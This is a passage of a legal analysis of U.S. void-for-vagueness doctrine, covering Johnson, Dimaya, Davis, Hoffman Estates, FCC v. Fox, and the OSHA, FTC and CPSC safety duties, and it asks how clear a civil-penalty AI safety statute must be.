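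In *Johnson*, Scalia wrote that other risk laws were safe because most had no confusing list and almost all applied to real conduct. *Dimaya* left legislatures with only the second reason to rely on. Section 16(b) had no such list, which may have made it easier to read, but the Court still struck it down because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and then decide whether an unspecified amount of risk was enough. The majority did not rule out that examples can help, since it had no list before it whose items posed similar risks.

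The government's last argument was that lower courts had disagreed less about section 16(b). Kagan listed car burglary, statutory rape, evading arrest and residential trespass as crimes on which appeals courts had reached opposite results. Roberts replied that many of these conflicts came from differences between state laws. New Mexico, for example, required proof that a car burglar had no permission to enter the car, but California did not. Such differences may explain the conflict over car burglary, but it's hard to tell how many of the others they explain. Kagan also pointed out that the government seldom needed section 16(b), since immigration law names about 80 other crimes as aggravated felonies.

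Those named crimes, which include murder and rape, remained grounds for deportation. Gorsuch stressed that Congress could add to them at any time or write a clearer residual clause, such as one covering every felony with a prison sentence above a stated length. In his view, vagueness doctrine is a procedural requirement that does not stop a legislature from pursuing any aim, provided that people can tell what the law requires of them.

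### The government changes its argument

Thomas had proposed another way to avoid the vagueness problem in *Dimaya*. Like Alito in *Johnson*, he wanted judges to look at what the offender had actually done. Kagan and three colleagues rejected this reading and noted that Alito had presented it in "prepackaged form" for the government to "take off the shelf", but the government had not used it. Gorsuch would not decide the question without hearing argument on it. He also saw a third possible reading, under which a crime would qualify only if it *always* involved a risk of force.

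In the next case, the government did adopt Alito's argument. Maurice Davis and Andre Glover had robbed a string of gas stations in Texas. As Kavanaugh described it, one man would point a short-barrelled shotgun at an employee while another took cigarettes and demanded money, and the spree ended in a high-speed car chase. Both men were convicted of robbery and conspiracy, and Davis was also convicted of possessing a gun as a felon. These convictions carried maximum sentences of 70 years in prison for Davis and 100 for Glover.

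Prosecutors also charged them under section 924(c), which adds a separate sentence for using, carrying or possessing a gun in connection with a federal "crime of violence". The minimum was five years, or ten for a short-barrelled shotgun and 25 for a repeat violation. Each man was convicted of two violations and received an extra 35 years. One violation rested on a robbery, which qualified because force is an element of the crime. The other rested on conspiracy to rob, which is complete once people agree to the robbery, whether or not anyone uses force. The conspiracy could therefore count as a crime of violence only under the residual clause, section 924(c)(3)(B), whose wording was almost identical to section 16(b).

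In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government admitted that the clause was void if judges had to imagine an ordinary case. It now argued that a jury should decide whether the defendant's own conduct had created a substantial risk of force. A heading in the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* described the definition as one that "focuses on actual, not imagined, offense conduct".

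Gorsuch, writing for himself, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, accepted that this reading, which bases the test on the facts of each case, "would avoid the vagueness problems that doomed the statutes in *Johnson* and *Dimaya*". He also accepted that it would be practical. In those two cases a judge would have had to reconstruct an old crime from whatever records survived, and might have had to find facts that the Constitution reserves for a jury. Under section 924(c) the jury was already hearing evidence about the violent crime, so it could easily answer one more question. He acknowledged that it "might have been a good idea" for Congress to write the clause that way.

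The four dissenters also thought a risk standard applied to a defendant's conduct was constitutional, so the whole Court agreed on the point. That agreement wasn't a holding, because the majority concluded Congress had written a different kind of clause. Even so, it's the clearest statement in the three cases of what a legislature may do.

### Why the text did not allow the new reading

Gorsuch started from the word "offense", which can mean a type of crime, such as fraud, or a particular act by a particular person. Section 924(c)(3) uses the word once, to introduce both halves of the definition, and everyone agreed that it meant the type of crime in the half about elements. The government needed it to mean the particular act in the other half. It gave the example of a law defining a "youthful gun crime" as an offense that has the use of a gun as an element "and is committed by someone under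 the age of 21". Gorsuch admitted that "offense" would have both meanings there, but he found nothing similar in section 924(c).

He pointed to the phrase "by its nature". The nature of a crime is what it normally involves, so the phrase would be an odd way for Congress to refer to what one defendant did on one occasion. A Justice Department regulation supported his reading. It denied early release to inmates whose offence presented a serious risk of force "by its nature or conduct", which seemed to treat the two as different things.

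He then noted that dozens of federal laws use the term "crime of violence" and take its definition from either section 16 or section 924(c), with no apparent pattern. If the section 924(c) definition alone depended on the defendant's actual conduct, courts would apply one test to someone who supplied explosives for a crime of violence and another to someone who supplied information about explosives.

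The history of the clause supported the same conclusion. Congress wrote the definition for section 16 in 1984 and copied it into section 924(c) two years later. By then some courts had held that selling drugs was not a crime of violence, because a sale can be peaceful even if the trade often isn't. Congress responded by adding drug trafficking to section 924(c) by name, without changing the definition's wording. Section 924(c) originally covered any federal felony, until Congress narrowed it to violent ones. Gorsuch thought the government's reading would largely undo this change, because most felonies look risky when the criminal brings a gun. The government said that selling counterfeit handbags while armed would not count, and Gorsuch asked how a jury was supposed to know that.

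Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought ordinary people would find Gorsuch's reading unnatural. He wrote that if you asked "John Q. Public" whether a particular crime posed a substantial risk of violence, he would want to know what happened. Gorsuch replied that the statute did not refer to a "particular crime". He added that the government had found nothing unnatural in the older reading for decades, until *Johnson* and *Dimaya* gave it a reason to prefer a different one.

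### Why the Court would not rewrite the clause

The government's last argument was that even if its reading was not the best one, judges should adopt any "fairly possible" reading that keeps a law constitutional. Alito had relied on the same principle in *Johnson*.

Gorsuch answered that the Court had sometimes used this principle to narrow a criminal law but had never used it to widen one. The government's reading would have extended the extra prison terms to people who committed a normally peaceful felony in a violent way. He acknowledged in a footnote that it would also have spared people who committed a normally violent felony peacefully. Still, some defendants would have faced added years under a meaning that nobody had given the statute before. He also did not want the principle to override lenity, an old rule that judges resolve doubts about the reach of a criminal law in the defendant's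 favour.

Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Davis* began, "In our constitutional order, a vague law is no law at all." Gorsuch reasoned that only Congress can create federal crimes, and a vague statute passes that job to prosecutors and judges, whom voters can't easily hold to account. A judge who supplies a clearer rule also takes over Congress's job, so on this view, courts should treat the law as void and let Congress try again. The Court had expressed a similar concern in *Kolender*, but *Davis* gave the separation of powers and fair notice equal weight.

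Gorsuch had defended this view in *Dimaya*, where he answered the historical doubts that Thomas had raised in *Johnson*. He wrote that English common law had already required clarity. A court could throw out an indictment that failed to state the offence with certainty, and a civil plaintiff had to start with a writ that described a specific kind of claim. Thomas repeated his doubts in dissent.

The majority in *Davis* listed ways for Congress to fix the clause. Congress could rewrite it to cover any felony that "based on the facts underlying the offense, involved a substantial risk" of force, wording Gorsuch took from a bill introduced in 2018. It could instead name the crimes, or choose them by their minimum penalties.

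State laws may have a better chance of surviving a vagueness challenge, because a state's highest court has the final say on what its statutes mean and can adopt a narrower reading that federal judges must accept. Joel Johnson (2023) argues in *Vagueness and Federal-State Relations* that the Supreme Court's vagueness decisions depend heavily on whether the law is federal or state. He traces the doctrine to the late nineteenth century, when the Court gained the power to review state criminal laws under the Fourteenth Amendment and state courts changed how they interpreted those laws. All three residual clauses were federal, so the Court could decide for itself what they meant.

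### Kavanaugh's dissent

Thomas and Alito joined Kavanaugh's dissent in full, and Roberts joined nearly all of it. Kavanaugh accused the majority of following *Johnson* and *Dimaya* "off the constitutional cliff". He thought the two precedents did not control because they concerned past convictions, whereas a jury in a section 924(c) trial considers the defendant's conduct in the crime being tried.

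Kavanaugh also expected the ruling to let thousands of violent offenders leave prison early, since prosecutors had used section 924(c) in tens of thousands of cases over 33 years. He gave the law some credit for the fall in gun crime, noting that the firearm murder rate had dropped by about half in 25 years. Gorsuch thought Kavanaugh's fears were exaggerated. When an appeals court throws out a section 924(c) conviction, it routinely sends the whole sentence back to the trial judge, who can increase the punishment for the remaining crimes. Kavanaugh's own reading would also have cast doubt on old convictions, because courts had reached them under the test he rejected.

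Kavanaugh's point about other risk laws has lasted better than his reading of section 924(c). He cited dozens of state and federal statutes that punish people for creating a substantial risk of harm, and argued that the majority had failed to account for this long tradition. Most of these statutes punish a person who "creates" a risk or "engages in conduct that creates" one, and none refers to an offence that "by its nature" involves a risk. Gorsuch took the list as proof that legislators know how to write a fact-based test when they want one. The two justices drew opposite conclusions about section 924(c) from the same statutes, but neither suggested that those statutes were vague.

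### Old sentences and advisory rules

In *Welch v. United States* (2016), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that *Johnson* applied to prisoners whose ordinary appeals were over, including Gregory Welch, who had been sentenced under the Armed Career Criminal Act before *Johnson*. New constitutional rules usually don't reach back that far, but Justice Kennedy classed this one as substantive because it changed which people the Act could punish. Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, thought *Johnson* concerned how Congress had defined a longer sentence, not which conduct it could punish, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Prison Legal News' *U.S. Supreme Court Holds Prior ACCA Ruling Retroactive* called the ruling a lifeline for thousands of federal prisoners.

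In *Welch*, Kennedy also repeated the Court's assurance that *Johnson* did not threaten the many laws that require a court to judge how risky a particular defendant's behaviour was. Kavanaugh quoted this passage in *Davis*.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Beckles v. United States* (2017) shows that the same words can be void in one document and valid in another. The federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges on sentence length, contained a residual clause that Beckles said was worded exactly like the one in *Johnson*, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules sentencing guidelines not subject to vagueness challenges* (2017). As in *Johnson*, the crime at issue was possession of a sawed-off shotgun. Beckles lost 7–0, with Kagan taking no part. Thomas wrote that the guidelines could not be void for vagueness because they only guided the judge's choice within a range fixed by statute. He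 added that a contrary ruling would have endangered the other factors that judges must weigh at sentencing, many of which looked at least as unclear.

*Beckles* is a narrow decision, and a legislature that attaches penalties to a vague clause cannot rely on it. Sotomayor agreed with the result but, according to the Federalist Society, thought defendants should be able to challenge the sentencing guidelines as vague because of how strongly they influenced sentences.

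### After Davis

Prisoners soon relied on *Davis* to challenge old convictions. One was the defendant in *United States v. Taylor* (2022), a different case from the 1990 *Taylor*. He had admitted to conspiracy and attempted robbery, and he asked a court to cancel his section 924(c) conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the government neither asked it to reconsider *Davis* nor opposed applying the ruling to his case.

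Vagueness came up again in 2026, in a challenge to the federal law that bars an "unlawful user" of illegal drugs from having a gun. Ali Hemani, who had told officers that he smoked marijuana about every other day, argued that the law was vague and violated the Second Amendment. The government said it applied the law only to "habitual" users. His lawyers answered that this word was no clearer, according to the Texas Standard, a radio news programme. The Court sided with him unanimously, according to NTD's *Supreme Court Narrows Law That Bars Drug Users From Owning Guns*. Whichever argument carried more weight, the case is a poor guide to risk clauses because the disputed words described a type of person and did not require anyone to estimate a risk.

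Before the Supreme Court decided *Davis*, federal appeals courts had split over whether the residual clause in section 924(c) was vague. At least four, including the one that heard Davis's own appeal, found that it was, while three others upheld it by reading it as a test of the defendant's actual conduct. The Supreme Court rejected that reading but agreed that a test of actual conduct would not be vague. Since then, no appeals court appears to have used *Davis* to strike down a risk standard that a jury applies to what the defendant did.

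Judges remain less certain about when someone can challenge a law as invalid on its face. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal district court called the case law on this question "limited and unclear". The court suggested that such a challenge might succeed, even where free speech is not at stake, if a law carries a "high risk" of arbitrary enforcement.

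## Do laws with only civil penalties have to be as clear?

*Johnson* and *Davis* involved extra years in prison, and *Dimaya* involved deportation. Most AI safety statutes instead impose civil penalties on companies. The Supreme Court has said for decades that it tolerates more vagueness in such laws, but it has not said how much more. The government relied on this tolerance to defend section 16(b) in *Dimaya* and lost, but the five justices who ruled against it did not agree on why the argument failed.

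### The Hoffman Estates factors

In *Johnson*, Alito cited *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) for the all-applications rule. In that case, the Supreme Court also listed factors that affect how clear a law must be.

The Flipside, a shop in an Illinois village, sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories. In 1978 the village began requiring a $150 licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licensed shop had to swear that none of its employees had a drug conviction, and it had to record each buyer's name and address for the police. Violations carried a fine of $10 to $500, and each day counted as a new offence. Guidelines from the village attorney exempted white cigarette paper and always covered "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. Whether they covered a pipe depended on what the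 shop displayed near it.

The owner asked which of his goods needed a licence. The attorney advised him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection", and he did. He then sued, before the village had fined him. An appeals court struck the ordinance down, partly because it might cover paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Marshall wrote that the vagueness the Constitution allows depends partly on the kind of law, and he gave these factors:

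| Factor | Effect on the test | Marshall's reason | The village's ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic regulation | less strict | the subject is often narrow, and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act | regulated shops' sales |
| A chance to seek clarification | less strict | a business can ask officials or use an administrative process | the village had a procedure for requesting interpretations, which Flipside did not use |
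| Civil penalties | less strict | the consequences of imprecision are "qualitatively less severe" | fines only |
| Scienter | less strict | it helps most with fair notice | a shop cannot market an item for drug use without intending that use |
| Threat to free speech or other constitutional rights | stricter | people may give up protected conduct | no significant effect on speech |

Marshall called the last of these factors "perhaps the most important". He didn't say how much weight the others carry, and they can point in different directions. The village's ordinance imposed only fines, but its lawyer admitted at oral argument that it was "quasi-criminal". Few shops would want to brand themselves as sellers of drug equipment, and few customers would sign a register that the police could read. Marshall thought that this stigma might justify "a relatively strict test". A state therefore can't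 be sure that a court will apply the lenient test just because its statute calls the penalty civil.

He did not have to choose between the tests, because he held that the ordinance was clear enough for Flipside even under the criminal one. The shop's co-operator admitted selling roach clips, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything except smoking cannabis. Flipside displayed *High Times* and the *Marijuana Grower's Guide* near its pipes, in the same section as a sign saying buyers of "head supplies" had to be 18. The leniency for economic and civil laws did not affect the result, and a developer could point that out if a state relied on that leniency. But the list has lasted as a framework. Rice's law review article *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes it as a set of "blunt categorizations" that determine how rigorously a court reviews a law.

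Other parts of the opinion help a government that defends a business regulation. Marshall distinguished a law that sets an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from one that sets no standard at all, and under his all-applications rule only the second kind was void on its face. He accepted trade vocabulary as notice because anyone in the drug paraphernalia business could find out what a roach clip was. The village's attorney, president and police chief had shown confusion about which items the ordinance covered, but Marshall gave little weight to arbitrary enforcement because nobody had enforced the ordinance yet and the village could still narrow it by regulation. He thought the main question in a facial challenge to a business regulation was whether the law gave fair warning.

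Later decisions have weakened some of this. A year later, in *Kolender*, the Court called arbitrary enforcement a more important concern than notice, though that case involved a criminal law and a pedestrian rather than a shop. In *Johnson* it rejected the idea that one clear application saves a vague provision. Neither decision withdrew what Marshall wrote about economic regulation and civil penalties.

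A frontier developer looks like a strong candidate for the lenient test. It is a business with lawyers, it plans its products well ahead, and it faces a fine rather than a prison term. Two of the other factors depend on the drafter, who can require proof of knowledge and let an agency answer questions about the law. A duty that controls what a developer publishes, or what its model may tell people, could bring in the speech factor and cancel much of the leniency.

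### Four votes for the strictest test

In *Dimaya* the government quoted Marshall's remark about civil penalties and pointed out that deportation is a civil matter. It concluded that a law too vague for a prison sentence might still be clear enough for a deportation order. According to The New York Times, the government claimed in its brief that the Court had struck down civil provisions under the due process clause only when they were so unintelligible that they supplied "no standard at all".

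If the Court had accepted that any standard is clear enough for a civil penalty, a vagueness challenge to one would almost never succeed. Even the clause in *Johnson* set some kind of standard, and so would a law that told developers to avoid "serious harm."

In *Dimaya*, Justice Kagan answered with *Jordan v. De George* (1951), a deportation case about the phrase "crime involving moral turpitude". The Court had tested that phrase by the rules for criminal laws because deportation is so grave, and had upheld it. Kagan added that an immigrant may fear deportation more than jail, that deportation had become closely tied to criminal convictions, and that section 16(b), unlike the provision in *Jordan*, was itself part of a criminal statute. She concluded that the government "cannot take refuge in a more permissive form" of the doctrine and had to show that section 16(b) was materially clearer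 than the clause in *Johnson*.

Only Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor joined this part of Kagan's opinion, so UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis* describes it as a plurality view. It would also do little to help a company challenge a fine, because Kagan's argument depended on the gravity of deportation and she did not question Marshall's general statement that civil laws need less clarity. A judge could accept her whole argument and still apply the lenient test to an AI statute.

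### Gorsuch and the severity of civil penalties

Gorsuch, the fifth vote against section 16(b), did not think that deportation deserved special treatment. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* quotes him asking why Congress should have to speak more clearly when it deports a lawful resident than when it confines a citizen indefinitely, takes his home, or strips him of "a business license essential to his family's living." Gorsuch wrote that he could "think of no good answer."

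He thought the government misunderstood the relationship between civil and criminal law. Modern civil penalties include fines meant to confiscate rather than compensate, and he considered some civil penalties harsher than the punishment for a felony. If severity decides how clear a law must be, many civil laws need to be as clear as criminal ones. He argued that any need for a stricter standard in criminal cases was a reason to raise the criminal standard, not to let the civil standard be "buried below it". He read the Due Process Clause, which protects property as well as liberty, as requiring fair notice before the government takes either.

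Cause of Action, an advocacy group, extended the argument from immigration to civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property through a civil case. A state's demand for a multimillion-dollar penalty from an AI company would fit Gorsuch's description of a severe civil sanction at least as well.

Gorsuch wrote this part of his opinion only for himself, however, and he left some room for exceptions. He claimed only that due process would not "often" require less clarity in civil cases. Cori Alonso-Yoder (2018), a law professor commenting on the decision for the George Washington Law Review, notes that Gorsuch acknowledged the Court's precedents may call for a less stringent test in some civil settings. He was not persuaded that *Dimaya* involved one of them.

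Gorsuch also answers only one of Marshall's reasons for leniency. He showed that civil penalties can be as severe as criminal ones, so the civil label is a poor guide to how much harm a vague law does. But Marshall also reasoned that businesses can protect themselves, for example by reading the statute before they act and asking an official what it means. A larger fine does not make either harder. A judge might therefore agree with Gorsuch about a nurse who loses her licence and still expect more of a company with a legal department.

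### The dissenters

Chief Justice Roberts and the three justices who joined his dissent thought section 16(b) was clear enough even for a criminal law, so they did not need to decide whether a weaker test applied.

Thomas went further in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent in *Dimaya*, though Kennedy and Alito did not join the parts described here. He repeated his doubts about the whole vagueness doctrine and said they were even stronger for deportation. He cited the Alien Friends Act of 1798, which let the president expel any non-citizen he judged dangerous. Its defenders argued that residence was a privilege, and that taking it away deprived nobody of "life, liberty, or property". Thomas added that the Court had since upheld immigration terms, such as "psychopathic personality", that it would probably not have tolerated in a criminal statute. He wrote that it had never held an immigration law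 void for vagueness before *Dimaya*.

This history does little to help a state defend a fine. A company that pays a civil penalty loses its own money, which is property under any view. Thomas's argument would be more useful to a government that had withdrawn something it had granted, such as a permit.

No majority in *Dimaya* settled how clear a law must be if its only penalty is an ordinary civil fine. Four justices relied on a feature of deportation that fines do not share. Gorsuch would have required nearly the same clarity in most civil cases, and the dissenters either did not reach the question or doubted the whole vagueness doctrine.

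### When is a civil fine penal?

Three years earlier, Thomas had dealt with civil fines in a footnote to his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson*. He wrote that the Court had used the vagueness doctrine against both penal and non-penal laws, and he defined "penal" to include laws that authorize criminal punishment as well as laws that authorize fines or forfeitures and enforce them "through civil rather than criminal process". A payment is penal, on his definition, if the government demands it as punishment for breaking a regulatory rule. His definition excludes taxes and laws that require a public institution to dismiss an employee.

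By this definition, nearly every civil penalty in an AI safety statute would be penal, since the state would be punishing a developer for breaching a regulatory duty. Thomas still might not strike such a statute down, because by his account early judges read vague penal laws narrowly instead. A judge who followed him might leave an AI catch-all clause in force but read it to cover only harms close to those the statute lists. That reading would not help a developer accused over one of the listed harms.

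The footnote is not binding. It is a definition that Thomas took from a textbook on statutory interpretation, in an opinion no other justice joined. But it shows that Thomas, the justice most hostile to the vagueness doctrine, groups civil fines with criminal punishment, while Marshall, who accepted the doctrine, treated them as milder.

### Seven seconds of television

Civil sanctions failed for lack of fair notice in a broadcasting case. Federal law makes it a crime to broadcast indecent language, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also enforces the ban with civil fines, called forfeitures. Under the FCC's 2001 guidance, dwelling on or repeating offensive material counted towards a finding of indecency, and a passing reference counted against one.

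The singer Cher used an expletive during a live awards show on Fox in 2002, and Nicole Richie used two at the next year's show. In February 2003 an episode of *NYPD Blue* on ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004, after the singer Bono had sworn at the Golden Globes, the FCC changed its policy and decided that a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts. It imposed no fine on Fox but fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in total.

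In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that laws regulating "persons or entities" must give fair notice of what they forbid or require. The government conceded that Fox had not had reasonable notice about the expletives, but argued that this didn't matter because Fox had paid nothing. Kennedy rejected the argument because the FCC could still use its indecency finding to increase a later penalty, despite its promises, and the finding could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers.

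The government's case against ABC relied on a 1960 FCC statement that televising nudes "might well raise a serious question". Kennedy called the statement isolated and ambiguous. He also cited an FCC ruling from before the episode aired, which found 30 seconds of nude buttocks "very brief" and not indecent in context. The Court set aside the orders against both networks.

Kennedy did not mention a weaker test for civil penalties. He applied the ordinary fair-notice rule to two large media companies, even though both had lawyers and years of FCC decisions to consult. The case is probably the best precedent for a company facing a civil fine, but the broadcasts were speech, and Kennedy said that vagueness raises special concerns there. He also said the lack of notice would have been a problem after "a regulatory change this abrupt on any subject", which makes the case useful outside broadcasting,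 though he was not deciding such a case.

The Court also left the FCC's current indecency policy alone. It objected to how the agency had treated these two networks, and did not hold that the word "indecent" was too vague. If a state attorney general published guidance that an AI law does not cover a certain kind of harm, then sued a developer for failing to prevent it, the developer could rely directly on *Fox*. If the attorney general had published nothing, the developer would have a harder time, because it could not point to a change of position and would have to argue that the statute's wording was too vague.

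### Does a larger fine require a clearer law?

Kennedy wrote that the 1960 statement was not enough notice for fining ABC more than $1 million over "allegedly impermissible speech". Because he mentioned both the amount of the fine and its subject, it's hard to tell whether a penalty of the same size for, say, late paperwork would have troubled him as much.

In 2010 the appeals court in the same litigation, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had gone further and struck down the FCC's whole indecency policy. It found that broadcasters had to drop controversial programmes or risk "massive fines or possibly even loss of their licenses". But it was mainly worried that the policy would keep programmes off the air, and the Supreme Court decided the case on the narrower ground of notice.

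Marshall's factors did not include the size of a fine. The ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* carried a maximum fine of $500 a day, and he considered a stricter test for it because of its stigma. Under categories as blunt as those Rice describes, a court would start with a strict test for a $500 criminal fine and a lenient one for a $5 million civil penalty. That is hard to defend if the test is supposed to depend on how much a person or company stands to lose.

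Federal appeals courts have to follow *Hoffman Estates* until the Supreme Court overrules it, so they start with the lenient test for any civil penalty on a business, whatever the amount. *Dimaya* does not require otherwise. When no single reason has five votes, lower courts generally follow the narrowest one that supports the result, and Kagan's reason, which covers only deportation, is narrower than Gorsuch's. A court that wanted to be stricter could still put a punitive fine in Marshall's quasi-criminal category. That would be easier to argue if the statute also required the state to publish its finding that a company had endangered the public, since publication would add the stigma Marshall had in mind.

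A state would answer that a company facing a penalty in the millions has good reason to pay for legal advice before it acts. That's a fair reply if the advice can settle what the law requires. But the contractor in *Connally* had an official answer from the labour commissioner, and the Court still found the law too vague.

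## Why have other open-ended safety duties survived?

Congress has written several safety duties in words about as loose as "serious potential risk", and federal courts still enforce them. Employers must remove "recognized hazards", businesses must avoid "unfair" practices, and sellers must report an "unreasonable risk" in their products. A drug law that carries long prison terms covers chemicals that are "substantially similar" to banned ones. Loose wording alone therefore can't explain why the Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Johnson*.

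### Recognized hazards at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 relies mainly on detailed safety standards from the Labor Department. For dangers that no standard covers, its general duty clause requires every employer to keep its workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are "likely to cause", death or serious physical harm. Judge Bazelon called this clause a "catch-all" in the D.C. Circuit's 1981 *Whirlpool Corporation* decision.

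The penalties are civil and often small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the clause through inspections, citations and penalties. An employer can appeal to an independent review commission and then to a federal appeals court. In a 1981 case on Justia, an administrative judge had cut a logging company's fine over missing seat belts from $500 to $200.

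The D.C. Circuit requires the government to prove that a hazard existed in the workplace, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it caused or was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it. An employer that knows about a hazard can't avoid liability by showing that its competitors don't know about it.

The clause survived its latest vagueness challenge in the D.C. Circuit's *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2026). In December 2022, three TCP employees were lowering tools by cable into a Texas gas well when the pressure rose. The site's supervisor told another contractor to release it. That contractor opened one valve without checking that another was fully shut, and the sudden pressure burst a corroded pipe. The pipe whipped around and struck several people. Two workers from other companies died,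 and one TCP employee went to hospital. TCP had not supplied the pipe or run the operation, but the Labor Department cited it for letting its employees stand too close. An administrative judge set the penalty at $6,250.

TCP argued that the clause was unconstitutionally vague as applied to it because workers in the oil and gas industry are always near pressurized equipment, so the company could not have known that standing near some was illegal. The court answered that the citation concerned one operation, the release of pressure from the well. It relied on its earlier rulings that an employer has fair notice when it could have prevented the hazard and when "a reasonably prudent employer in the industry" would have realized that the law called for the precaution the government proposes.

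The evidence about the industry was strong. The government's expert, with about 35 years of safety experience, testified that employers routinely kept people 100 feet from the wellhead during comparable work. He said the industry had chosen that distance partly so that workers would not have to do complicated calculations in the field. Nobody standing farther away was hurt. TCP's own supervisor testified that he knew the pipe could explode or whip around, and its employees admitted that the company had no procedure for this danger.

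The statute doesn't specify a safe distance, but the industry had one, so TCP, unlike Montana's drivers, had a number to check its conduct against. The court added that it was not requiring a 100-foot zone every time someone releases pressure from a well, so the next company still has to use some judgment. The court did not rely on the leniency that *Hoffman Estates* allows for civil penalties, so its reasoning might also help a government defend a much larger fine.

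Courts have also applied the clause to hazards that are harder to measure than gas pressure, such as workplace violence. Hospitals know from experience that some patients will attack staff, even if they can't predict which ones. The D.C. Circuit (2020) considered a citation against a psychiatric hospital for failing to protect staff from aggressive patients, and later used the fair-notice test from that case against TCP. In February, the Tenth Circuit (2026) reviewed a $13,494 fine against another hospital, Cedar Springs, also over workplace violence. The government had proposed precautions such as bringing in staff with security training and investigating each violent incident. According to Starobin, writing on a health-care law site, the court reaffirmed OSHA's authority to apply the clause to workplace violence.

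OSHA has had more trouble with a broad rule of its own, which makes construction employers responsible for requiring workers to wear appropriate protective equipment. One appeals court, in an opinion on Justia, found that officials' interpretations of the rule had a "checkered history" that supported the employer's vagueness challenge more than any single reading. The FCC had a similar problem in *Fox*, since a company cannot learn what a rule means from an agency that keeps changing its interpretation. The court also worried that very specific rules would leave large loopholes and let careless employers escape.

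Another appeals court accepted a similar rule about protective shoes for dock workers. Its opinion, also on Justia, borrowed an objective test from an earlier case, under which a judge considers whether a reasonable person would have recognized a danger of foot injuries. The court agreed that OSHA had written the rule as precisely as the "myriad conceivable situations" allowed.

### Unfair data security

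The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress later limited "unfair" to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses this power against companies that protect customers' data poorly, although the Act doesn't mention data security.

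Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015), the breaches allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and led to $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to use encryption, firewalls and hard-to-guess passwords. The FTC Act provides no fine for a first unfair practice, so the agency sued for a court order.

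Wyndham asked the trial judge to dismiss the case and, when she refused, appealed to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. It argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. The court held that the company needed notice only that the ban on unfair practices could apply to data security, according to Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*. The law firm Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) quotes the court's statement that Wyndham was "not entitled to know with ascertainable certainty" what the FTC expected.

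Judges require that higher degree of notice when an agency punishes someone under its own interpretation of a law and wants the courts to defer to that interpretation. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no interpretation that deserved deference and that judges should interpret the word "unfair" for themselves. On that view, the only question was whether the company could have foreseen that a court might find its practices unfair. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2015) noted that the court found the notice fair partly because of the FTC's earlier cases. The FTC had also published a guide to data security for businesses.

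These sources gave weaker notice than the practice at gas wells. Most of the earlier cases had ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them and were never tested at trial. A hotel manager who wanted to know the law would have had to read complaints against other businesses and guess which alleged failures mattered most. Still, Wyndham had little ground to complain, because the first breach had shown it that its defences did not work, and hackers got in twice more.

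The ruling came before any trial. It allowed the FTC to continue with its case, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses the Third Circuit Upholding the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's* (2015). The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair. The company settled later that year without paying a fine.

Three years later the FTC lost a data-security case because the wording of its own order was imprecise. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, threw out an order telling a medical laboratory to set up a reasonable security programme. The court found that the order did not tell the laboratory to stop doing anything in particular, so a judge could not fairly punish a company for disobeying it. The decision left the statute alone, because the court assumed without deciding that careless security could be an unfair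 practice. A legislature may therefore be able to use a general standard that an agency cannot just repeat in an order to one company.

### Reporting an unreasonable risk

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a business that makes, imports, distributes or sells a consumer product must "immediately" tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it learns of "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death" or a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard". The duty applies once the business has information that reasonably supports either conclusion, even without proof. A knowing failure to report can bring a civil penalty. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) adds that directors, officers and agents who act knowingly and willfully can go to prison for up to five years.

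This wording is at least as open as the clause in *Johnson*. "Could create a substantial product hazard" combines a possibility with an unspecified amount of danger. The CPSC's regulations make the duty easier to follow by interpreting "immediately" as within 24 hours and presuming that ten working days are enough to investigate whether a report is required, but they do not give a number for "unreasonable".

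The most severe punishments under this duty followed fires in dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree and sold by its American affiliate, Gree USA. According to the indictment, Gree USA part-owners Simon Chu and Charley Loh saw a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier in July 2012. Arnold & Porter reports that the companies did not tell the CPSC about the defect until June 2013. Prosecutors said the two men kept quiet because they did not want to pay for a recall. The CPSC later linked the recalled machines to more than 450 reported fires and $19 million in property damage. *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (Grooms, Kaye and Howsare, 2025) cites CPSC warnings that connect at least four deaths to the machines.

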